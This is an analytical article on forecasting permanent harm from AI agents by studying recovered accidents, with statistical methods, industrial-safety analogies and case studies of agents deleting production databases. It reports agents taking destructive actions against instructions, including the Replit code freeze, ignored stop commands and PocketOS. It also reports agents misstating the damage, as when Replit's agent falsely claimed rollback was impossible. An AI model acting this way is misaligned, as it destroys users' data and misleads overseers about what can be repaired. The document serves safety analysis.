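# Using recoverable AI agent accidents to forecast unrecoverable ones

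## Agent accidents and the question of forecasting permanent harm

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Agents sometimes delete data, send messages or change live systems against the wishes of the people using them. In some cases someone restores a backup or reverses the change, and the owner loses little more than time, but in others the loss is permanent.

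One way to estimate how often AI agents will cause permanent harm is to study the accidents that people repaired. This is attractive because permanent losses are rare per unit of use, so there is little direct evidence about them, while recoverable accidents are more common. Whether the method works depends on how the two kinds of accident are related.

### A routine task

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its AI coding agent, describes an ordinary job in which a programmer types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each step involves tool calls, in which the model writes a request, other software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks its next step.

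That other software, the harness, runs the tool calls, asks the user for approval where the settings require it, and keeps logs and restore points. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model usually makes the mistake, but the harness strongly affects whether anyone can undo it. Claude Code copies each file before the model edits it, so a user can restore the earlier version. These checkpoints cover only changes to files, not actions on remote systems such as databases or deployments.

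Suppose the agent in the example rewrites the wrong source file. The programmer rewinds the session and loses a minute. Now suppose the test suite is connected to a live customer database, and the agent empties a table to get a clean run. The harness has no copy of the table, so recovery depends on whether the company kept a backup, how old the backup is and how soon somebody notices. The agent's error may be much the same in both cases (a wrong belief about what it was safe to change), but the outcomes are very different. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

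### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Here, an accident is an event in which an agent causes an effect its user or operator did not want, with no attacker involved. It is recoverable if someone can restore the prior state, or a state the owner accepts as equivalent, and unrecoverable if no available means can restore what was lost. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an unrecoverable accident in which an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to mass-delete her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

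A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for example when the harness prompts for approval to empty the table and the programmer refuses. In a recovered accident, harm begins and someone then undoes it. A recovered accident gives a forecaster evidence about the backups as well as the agent, while a refused deletion gives none about the backups.

The word "incident" is less settled. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, restricts it to events that cause actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "hazards". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also limits agent incidents to events that cause harm. *Designing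 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes both harm events and near misses, and notes that the field has no consensus definition. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events, so two counts of "incidents" over the same period could differ by a factor of hundreds because of the definition alone. Both the OECD's definition and Wei and Heim's also include deliberate misuse, which "accident" excludes.

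The OECD's term "serious incident" does not match "unrecoverable accident" either. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. It also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, and only there must the harm be irreversible as well as serious. The permanent loss of one person's photographs would probably not be a serious incident, while a costly outage that engineers fully repaired might qualify as serious harm to property. Severity, meaning the size of the harm in money, lost records, hours of outage or another stated unit, is therefore separate from recoverability, and forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

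### Rates and units of exposure

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of agent activity in which they could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in units such as tool calls, turns or sessions. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, a turn runs from a user's message to the end of the agent's response and may contain any number of tool calls. A session, in the same glossary, consists of many turns.

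The choice of unit depends partly on what a company can observe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's own product, but analyses single tool calls for customers who build agents on its models, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link those customers' separate requests into sessions. The unit also affects the result. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. An accident rate per turn counts both as equal exposure, and it could rise simply because people started setting longer tasks.

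In the same study, Anthropic used a model to classify actions, and 0.8% were marked as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, a million tool calls would include about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. Users presumably wanted most of these actions, so the figure is not an accident rate, but it indicates where permanent harm could arise.

### Why a direct count fails

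When many sessions have passed without permanent harm, statisticians ask how high the true rate could be without making that record surprising. The obvious method, counting the losses, would give an estimate of zero, which is not credible.

If each of n independent sessions has a chance p of permanent loss, the chance that all n pass without loss is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit that appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For large n, this is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which is why the approximation is called the "rule of three".

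A million clean sessions thus give an upper bound of 3 in a million. If the true rate were exactly that, a million sessions would still all be clean about one time in twenty. The risk is small for a single user, but across a hundred million sessions it would mean about 300 permanent losses. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million sessions without a permanent loss, all with agents similar enough to share one rate. Research samples are much smaller. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. If none of them had involved a permanent loss, the bound would be 7.5 in a million.

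Deliberate tests of agents are smaller still. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt known agent accidents as test environments and ran two commercial coding agents in ten of them without supervision. Across nine of the ten, each product caused harm in 0 of 27 sessions. The exact upper bound for 27 clean trials is 10.5%, so the true rate could still be one session in ten. In the remaining replication, a file deletion involving placeholder files, both products caused the harm in every incident session. The bound from the other nine could not rule this out, because it applies only to the mix of situations that produced the data.

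The rule also assumes that observers would have noticed a loss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for harm. If an agent deletes a file in March, the loss may go unnoticed until someone tries to open the file in December.

Other information can improve on an estimate based on the count alone. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) rework an example about a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old contrast agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues use that knowledge to set a prior distribution with the weight of 28 patients,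 combine it with the results from the 167 patients, and obtain a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the original bound. The lower limit is justified only if experience with the old contrast agent is informative about the new one.

Recovered accidents could serve the same role as the old contrast agent. The rate of permanent loss equals the rate of accidents multiplied by the non-recovery probability q, the chance that an accident of a given class ends in permanent loss. Splitting the rate this way does not by itself tighten the bound on permanent loss. Suppose a million sessions contain 300 accidents and people recover from all of them. The rule of three then puts q at no more than 3/300, or 1%. Multiplying 300 per million by 1% gives 3 per million, the same bound that the sessions give directly, because the number of accidents cancels out.

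To do better, an analyst needs to know more than that each case was recovered. Details of the cases can help, such as how large the loss was before the repair or whether the backup existed only by luck. A larger collection of accidents from elsewhere could also narrow the estimate of q more than 300 cases can. Both approaches require assumptions that the rule of three did not need.

### Four premises

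The inference from recovered accidents to permanent ones rests on four premises.

1. Shared causes: recovered and unrecovered accidents arise from the same causes, and circumstances such as a backup or an early discovery separate them.
2. A usable link: an analyst can calculate the chance or the size of permanent harm from the recovered cases.
3. A representative record: the accidents that analysts know about resemble the accidents that happen, or analysts know enough about the gaps to correct for them.
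4. Stability over time: the relation between recovered and permanent accidents will hold for future agents.

The emptied customer table supports the idea that recoverable and unrecoverable accidents share causes, since whether the same mistake does permanent harm depends on whether the company has a recent backup. Outsiders can seldom check whether real accidents share causes in this way. Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to the system's design, the task and tools at hand, and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. They point out that public databases usually lack the agent's reasoning and activity logs, which an investigator would need to tell these causes apart.

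Even if recoverable and unrecoverable accidents share causes, forecasting the unrecoverable ones requires a quantitative link, either a value for q or a curve that relates small losses to large ones. A thousand files may have been lost and restored because of the same mistakes that destroy databases, but we can't estimate how often a database will be lost from that count alone.

The conditions under which agent accidents happen may not stay stable even over months. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Approval settings have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic described manual approval of each action as Claude Code's default. According to its current documentation, interactive terminal sessions start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks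 the risky ones. Accidents from before the change therefore occurred under different checks.

### The case against the inference

The opposing view is that recovered accidents may be a poor guide to the losses people most want to forecast, partly because of how accidents are reported. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism, such as undo or a checkpoint, after something went wrong in real work with an agent. Only 19 describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial recovery, 45 describe a failure and 10 are unclear. Hapuarachchi expects that successful recoveries are under-reported, so the 15% of reports describing a full recovery should not be read as a success rate. For 98 of the 128, the only evidence from users was complaints on the software site GitHub, where people write when things break. If the outcome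 of an accident influences whether anyone reports it, the proportion of permanent losses in the record is not an estimate of q. Drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against deriving the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Published figures for the share of agent failures that can't be undone vary widely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that the damage was unrecoverable in 40% of reports of agents damaging files where the outcome was known. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 42 of 695 interaction failures (6%) as having "no effective repair". The two collections cover different kinds of failure, and a forecaster can't assume that either percentage will hold for new agents.

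The deeper objection is that some accidents have no recovered counterparts. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) observes that readers may still know what a public message said after the agent deletes it. Disclosure of a secret has near misses, but once an outsider has read the secret, there is no restored state to study. Hapuarachchi checked 38 harnesses and runtimes for compensation, an action that offsets something the agent has already done in an external system. None offered it for the agent's own actions. For accidents without recovered counterparts, q may be close to one, and a forecast built on rewound files and restored databases would miss them.

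## What makes an accident recoverable

To forecast permanent harm, an analyst has to sort past accidents into those that people recovered from and those they did not. This is difficult because early reports can be wrong about whether a loss is permanent. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. The founder reported on a Saturday that three months of records were gone, then announced the following Monday that they were back.

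### What counts as recovery

So far, we have called an accident recoverable if someone can restore the prior state, or a state the owner accepts as equivalent. This definition works only if we specify which state must be restored, such as the contents of a customer table, and to what moment, normally just before the agent's action. Otherwise no accident would be recoverable, because nobody can give back the hours that a repair takes. The outage, the labour of repair and any loss of trust count towards the accident's severity.

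Restoring a state puts the missing records back, usually from a copy, while compensating for an effect leaves it in place and offsets it, as when a company sends a correction after a wrong invoice. Resuming work is weaker than either. If an agent crashes and continues from its last checkpoint, a file it deleted before the crash may still be missing.

Recovery from an accident is full when people restore every damaged record, and partial when they restore some but not all. Counting records gives a signed contract and a duplicate log entry the same weight, so an owner may prefer to weight records by value. Recovery is merely apparent when people believe they have restored everything but some of the damage remains. Hapuarachchi cites a user of Kilo Code, a coding agent, whose "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started. Someone who did not inspect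 the files could easily have thought the project was back to normal. A repair can also cause further loss. A user of another coding agent, Aider, ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost some of their own uncommitted work.

People can also mistakenly believe that a loss has happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on the support forum of the cloud provider Railway, danniel-porto (2026) complained that an agent had erased a database's storage volume while looking into a crash. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed both the removal and the replacement as "Discarded", so neither change had taken effect. If the bot was right, this was a near miss.

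The classification can change as repairs go on, so the non-recovery probability q depends on when it is measured. Let q(T) be the probability that the state is still not fully restored at time T after the accident. As T grows, q(T) falls or stays level, and the relevant q for permanent harm is the value at which it settles. An analyst using first-day reports observes something closer to q(one day), which can be much higher.

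### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

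When Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He believed that the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS had resumed work from a three-month-old copy of its data, and Crane had spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. Newer clients were still in the payment system but no longer in the database, and he expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

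On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that the customer is running again with all its data. He writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the user interface. He does not say which copy the engineers used.

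The database was fully recovered in about three days, but the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday could not be undone, since a booking record restored on Monday is little help to a customer who came for a car two days earlier. Bookings made over the weekend presumably went into the older copy, so someone would have had to merge them with the recovered data. An analyst who counts lost databases would record no permanent loss here, while one who counts the rental firms' lost business would probably record several small losses. Either method is defensible, but a forecast has to use the same one throughout.

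### Copies that the owner could not see

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, happened in a similar way. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the club's founder Alexey Grigorev, gives a timeline. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder, and when the agent unpacked it, the old state file replaced the current one. So when the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, it deleted the real infrastructure, including the database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard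 entries.

The automatic snapshots disappeared as well. Grigorev could see in a log that the system had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, which added about 10% to his bill. By 12:30 a.m. AWS support staff had found a snapshot that did not appear in his console. They restored it about a day after the deletion. One of the restored tables held 1,943,200 rows.

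Grigorev reports that AWS restored everything, but his account leaves a small doubt about whether the recovery was complete. If the restored snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it could not have included anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. He could not have detected this gap from a row count unless he knew how many rows there had been before. He certainly lost a day of service and a night's work. He also writes that, without the snapshot, the data from older courses would have been lost permanently, whereas he was already planning how to recover from the loss for the course then in progress.

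In the Replit case of July 2025, the user could have recovered his data all along. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the product when its agent deleted his live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. The agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, a day after he made the deletion public: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The engineer Vanlightly considers it lucky that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have treated recoverable data as permanently lost.

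Rolling back to a checkpoint discards every later change, including the user's edits and changes to the database, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive also promised Lemkin a refund, which would compensate him without restoring anything. Recovering the data did not restore Lemkin's confidence in the product. When the agent broke another code freeze on 20 July, he concluded that such tools had no way to enforce one. In a later video, he said the product had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people, which is another reason not to accept a count of records as proof of recovery.

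In all three cases the owner had good reason to think that the data was gone, for between a few hours and three days. In two of them, the agent's own description of the damage was wrong. Crane's agent called the deletion of a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but this deletion was reversible, and the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. Public records can also continue to give the wrong outcome. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. The monitor's entry on Grigorev's accident, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, also omits the restoration.

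### The same deletion with a different outcome

Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer deleted a production database through the same programming interface, with no agent involved. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes finding two volumes attached to one database service and deleting the wrong one. The customer asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup from before the deletion. A Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The thread ends there, with no sign that anyone recovered the data.

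If Railway kept disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab's later account implies, a copy of this database may have existed too. The outcomes may have differed because engineers searched harder for Crane's data, since he alerted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes and his story spread widely. The other customer's volume may have had no usable copy, or Railway may have restored it later without anyone updating the thread. The kind of deletion alone did not determine the outcome that each customer reported.

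A small difference in where a deletion happens can matter just as much. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the help PocketOS had received, after a command inside the database destroyed a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. Someone replied on the forum that the PocketOS safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. Here the volume was intact and only its contents were gone, so recovery depended on the customer's own backups. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's transaction log. The forum marks both this thread and antjanlaban's "Solved", although neither customer reports getting the data back.

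Defaults also differ between platforms. In Grigorev's case, the destroy command left no snapshot that he could use himself. The UK Ministry of Justice's cloud platform takes a final snapshot whenever Terraform destroys a database, according to its user guide. If an agent made Grigorev's mistake there, the team could restore the database from that snapshot.

Permissions affect recoverability because they determine whether one mistake can reach both the data and its backups. The agent at PocketOS used a stored access token, which Crane had created to manage web domains and did not know could also delete volumes. Crane says Railway offered no narrower token. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, the token let the agent delete the database and put its backups out of the customer's reach. Grigorev's setup had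 the same weakness, and he has since added backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, an automated job also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup works.

Lost data is recoverable only if someone notices the loss before the last copy expires and finishes the repair before the data stops being useful. Grigorev noticed within minutes because the course site went down. If an agent deletes an archive that people rarely open, the provider may have discarded its copies by the time anyone looks.

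### The television edit

Early reports in October 2026 made the loss of a television season look like a clear case of permanent harm by an AI agent. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The paper's unnamed sources said that a production company had let an AI agent into its server, where the agent deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. They said the project was impossible to recreate and put the loss at many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement. The premiere moved to 2027 from 22 November, the date given in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

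The claim about the agent did not hold up. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported on 19 October that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement, and that a backup had failed. The broadcaster might have reasons to prefer one explanation, but its investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case should not count as an agent accident unless new evidence emerges.

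The case is still useful for testing the definition. The edit is gone, but the raw footage survived, and the producers are cutting the season again. If TV4 accepts the new version as equivalent, the accident counts as recovered, despite the missed premiere and months of repeated work. TV4's programme director called the loss "no problem" apart from the time, because the raw material was still there, but an editor who cared about particular cuts might disagree.

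In the first hours, the three database deletions and the television edit all looked like permanent losses caused by agents, a count of four out of four. Now that the outcomes are known, the count is zero out of three, with the television case excluded. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of q, because these are famous cases, not a random sample. Even with a random sample, zero losses in three accidents would give an exact 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

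### Recovery in 50 agent systems

Hapuarachchi's study, with evidence up to 9 November 2026, grades 12 runtimes for long-running agents, 26 coding harnesses and 12 research prototypes on eight recovery mechanisms: checkpoints, retries, rollback, compensation, validation checks, human approval, sandboxing (isolating the agent) and logs for reconstructing a run. A mechanism counted as "exercised" only if an identifiable person or organisation reported using it in real work. Feature requests and general statements about usual practice did not qualify.

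All but two of the 38 runtimes and harnesses had at least one exercised mechanism. The 19 full recoveries among the 128 reports were spread unevenly across the mechanisms. Rollback led to a full recovery in only one of 15 reports, and some failed rollbacks also discarded the user's own work. Resuming from a checkpoint led to one full recovery, 13 partial recoveries and 13 failures in 27 reports. Typically, a session resumed only after the user had deleted stale lock files by hand, or it resumed without its settings. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves. Human approval led to seven full recoveries and nine failures in 22 reports. Some users stopped a runaway agent in time, but one user of Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, chose "allow always" for a stuck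 installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders.

Hapuarachchi warns against reading any of these figures as failure rates because of the reporting bias described earlier. Each of the 128 reports also represents one pairing of a system with a mechanism, so a product whose undo function failed a hundred people would appear only once under rollback. Many of the reports concern crashed or stuck sessions in which the agent may have harmed nothing. The study measures whether the run recovered rather than whether its files survived, and either can happen without the other.

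The outcomes were also hard to judge. Two AI models coded all the evidence independently. In 35 instances, both coded a mechanism as used in real work but differed on whether it had led to recovery. A blind procedure settled those differences, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, but no second person coded the reports. The models differed this often even with a written rulebook, so a forecaster who estimates q from brief incident summaries should expect some misclassified cases.

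### Effects outside the system

None of the 38 runtimes and harnesses compensates for an agent's effects on outside systems. Langflow and Letta come closest, but they only clean up their own earlier writes when a later step fails. Six of the 12 research prototypes document compensation, and three have evaluated it. One common design, the saga, pairs each step of a plan with an action that offsets it, such as cancelling an unwanted booking. Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real operation. The harnesses use approval and sandboxing to prevent outside effects, and they restore local files.

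This leaves people to deal with outside effects by hand, and how well they can do so depends on the effect. Suppose an agent publishes a password or an access key by mistake. The owner cannot undo the disclosure, but can cancel the key and issue a new one. If nobody used the old key in the meantime, the owner has lost some time but is in a position most would accept as equivalent to the one before. If someone used it to copy customer records, cancelling the key stops further copying but does not remove the existing copies. The owner may be able to tell which happened from access logs, if they exist and go back far enough. Without them, the case may stay unresolved, and the analyst should record it as unknown instead of recovered.

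An email is harder to repair once someone has read it. Cancelling the message before it leaves the sender's system is a full restoration, and some mail systems let the sender recall a delivered message that nobody has opened. After a recipient has read it, the sender can compensate by apologising, correcting a mistake or asking the recipient to delete the message. Compensation may be enough if the agent sent the wrong meeting time, because a correction replaces the only information that mattered, but not if the agent sent one client's confidential terms to another, who will still know them. The sender can usually confirm within a day that the message went out, but may never learn what the recipient did with it.

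## Whether mild and severe accidents have the same causes

Safety researchers were arguing about whether minor accidents can warn of major ones long before AI agents existed. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents of the same kind with no injury. Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious or disabling injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage.

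People often confuse two claims about these figures. One is that the ratio is fixed, so preventing half of the minor accidents would also prevent half of the major ones. The other, the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and major accidents have the same causes. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, blames this confusion for much of the inconclusive research on the subject. In her example of a level crossing, a collision may happen because the warning lights fail or a driver tries to beat the train, while the number of deaths depends on the train's speed and how many passengers it carries. The ratio of minor to major collisions could therefore vary from line to line even if the causes were the same everywhere.

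Forecasting permanent harm from agents requires only that mild and severe accidents have the same causes. If the ratio of severe to mild accidents differs between two companies because one has better backups, a forecaster can use a different non-recovery probability q for each company.

The shared causes can also appear in different proportions. Suppose 1,000 agent accidents have two causes. In 900 of them the agent mistakes one folder for another, and 1% of these end in permanent loss. In the other 100 it uses a credential with too many permissions, and 20% end in permanent loss. The credential accidents make up 80 of the 971 recovered accidents (8%) but 20 of the 29 permanent ones (69%). Someone who knew q for each cause could still forecast the permanent losses, because both causes appear among the recovered accidents. The premise would fail if some cause produced permanent losses but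 hardly any recovered accidents.

### Tests on the railways

The most direct tests of the common-cause hypothesis come from railways. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compares the causes of accidents and near misses at one UK company, and Wright's thesis describes the comparison in detail. She collected 240 incidents, of which 17 involved deaths or injuries, 25 involved damage and 198 were near misses. She assigned these incidents 750 causal codes of 21 kinds, such as lapses of attention, poor training and faulty procedures, and checked whether each kind made up a similar share of the codes at each level of severity.

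Only three of the 21 differed significantly, and all three were more common in the serious incidents. Knowledge-based errors, which people make when reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, made up 10% of the codes for deaths and injuries but 2% for near misses. The figures for training were 8% and 1%, and for procedures 17% and 7%. Wright concludes that the results give the hypothesis qualified support.

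The three differences may reflect who investigated the incidents rather than what caused them. Managers ran the formal inquiries into the more serious incidents, and Wright thinks they were inclined to name training and procedures as causes. Many of the near misses came from drivers' confidential reports, which she followed up herself. The other codes did not differ significantly, but real differences could have gone undetected because the 17 serious incidents yielded only 78 codes. If a cause had made up 10% of those and 5% of the near-miss codes, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

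Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, ran a similar test on incidents in which Dutch trains passed a stop signal, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. Wright points out in her thesis that a driver may make the same mistake at two places, but the track layout at one of them rules out a collision. Passing a stop signal closely resembles deleting a database, because a backup also affects the outcome without contributing to the mistake.

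Evidence from other fields is more mixed. Wright reviews a Finnish study in which Salminen and colleagues (1992) compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious but non-fatal ones and found that the distribution of 14 contributing factors differed significantly. Work habits, for example, made up 17% of the factors in the non-fatal accidents and 11% in the fatal ones. In blood transfusion, Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) compared the causes of near misses and actual events across 371 reports. They found no significant difference among events that had injured or killed a patient, or could have, but they did find one among harmless events. Their threshold for significance was strict (0.001), so they could have missed moderate differences. Still, the result fits the safety researcher Hale's (2000) suggestion that only near misses that could have caused serious harm are likely to share causes with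 serious accidents.

### Injuries that fell faster than deaths

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which lists Petersen and Roos as co-authors, rejects the common-cause hypothesis. It cites American figures in which the injury rate fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by only 67%. The share of injuries that were fatal or totally disabling therefore rose by about 65% (0.33/0.20 = 1.65).

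Wright replies that both rates fell, and that a change in the ratio is not evidence about causes. Prevention may have reduced accidents of every kind but made the remaining ones more dangerous, or it may have removed causes that seldom kill anyone. Other figures in the same edition favour the second explanation. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of the most severe cases. Wright would object that these are types of accident rather than causes, but precautions that prevent strained backs are unlikely to prevent electric shocks.

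People in industry have noticed the same divergence. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, described companies that had lowered their total injury rates while deaths continued as before. Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the exposures that led to deaths there had nothing to do with sprains and strains.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) uses much more data, from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. It tests whether a mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. When each kind of incident was analyzed separately, every additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.6, and every additional injury with lost or restricted workdays multiplied them by 1.10.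 Adjusting for hours worked and the other kinds of incident reduced the multiplier to 1.37 for disabling injuries and to 1.01 for injuries with lost or restricted workdays, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Much of the apparent link therefore came from the size of the mine, because a mine with more working hours tends to have more accidents of every kind. The same pattern could easily appear with agents. A company that runs ten times as many sessions as another will probably have more recovered accidents and more permanent losses, even if the two have different causes. Comparing raw counts across companies cannot show that mild and severe accidents have the same causes.

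### The Texas City explosion

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that workers restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. Liquid then spouted from a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour ignited.

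The refinery had a very low personal injury rate, which the CSB calls a misleading indicator of how safely BP was running the plant. The board's chair, Merritt, explains in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP had measured safety by injuries to individuals from events such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Better handrails would reduce that rate without making the tower less likely to overflow.

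In the years before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and most start-ups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. A record of them would have been much more useful for forecasting an explosion than a record of falls, even though it would have contained far fewer injuries. The number of deaths in 2005 also depended on circumstances outside the tower, including occupied trailers nearby and a source of ignition, probably an idling pickup truck.

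### Failures in 20,574 coding sessions

For coding agents, the equivalent of a slip or fall might be a bug in newly written code. Bugs are common and usually easy to fix, so they could dominate a count of mild accidents without providing much information about lost databases. The largest study of such failures in real use, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. The developers had made their session logs public, either by adding them to a public project or by opting into a tool that published them.

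Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected or corrected it. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed 29,896 candidate episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it removed those that the quotations did not support, for example because the developer had accepted what it flagged, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode by its form, cause, damage and resolution.

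In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The agent damaged code or some other part of the system in 1,372 episodes. The damage was labeled easily reversed in 1,361 of these, meaning that someone could undo it within the conversation or with a quick revert. It was labeled hard to reverse in the other 11, meaning that it required substantial reconstruction or was effectively permanent.

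The two groups differ greatly in where the damage occurred. Damage to external systems, such as live deployments, made up 3% of the easily reversed damage and 45% of the damage that was hard to reverse. Damage to code or task state, meaning the code the agent was working on, made up 76% and 9%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of episodes.

| Site of damage | Easily reversed | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
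|---|---|---|---|
| Code or task state | 1,039 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Other project files and history | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Environment or configuration | 28 | 1 | 3.4% |
| External systems | 44 | 5 | 10.2% |
| All | 1,361 | 11 | 0.8% |

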